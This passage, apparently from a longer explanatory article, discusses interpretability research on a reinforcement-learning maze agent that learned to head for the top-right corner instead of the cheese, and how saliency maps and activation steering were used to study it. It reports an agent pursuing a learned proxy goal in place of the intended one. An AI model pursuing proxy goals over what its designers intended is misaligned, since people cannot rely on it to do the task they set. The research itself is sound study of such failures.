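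Researchers who look inside the network still need such tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examines a maze agent, a mouse looking for cheese. Like the CoinRun agents, it had learned to head for a place, the top right corner, instead of the goal. The first layer's activations marked walls, paths and corners. In the next layer they examined, some activations marked the area near the mouse, but none singled out the cheese. The researchers could not tell whether the network ignored the cheese or represented it elsewhere.

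Trim and Grayston's saliency maps were also hard to interpret. For one maze, their paper describes the saliency near the cheese as high in one sentence and minimal in another. The agent moved away from the cheese, so they suggested that it might treat the corner as a stop on the way there. They then placed the agent in the corner, with the cheese at the bottom left. It moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. This counted against their explanation, although they tested it in only one maze.

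Access to the network also allows experiments that RISE cannot perform. According to Trim and Grayston, an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, steered a similar agent through the maze by changing selected activations. Such an experiment shows that those activations affect where the agent goes, but tests in other mazes are needed to find out whether they have the same effect there.
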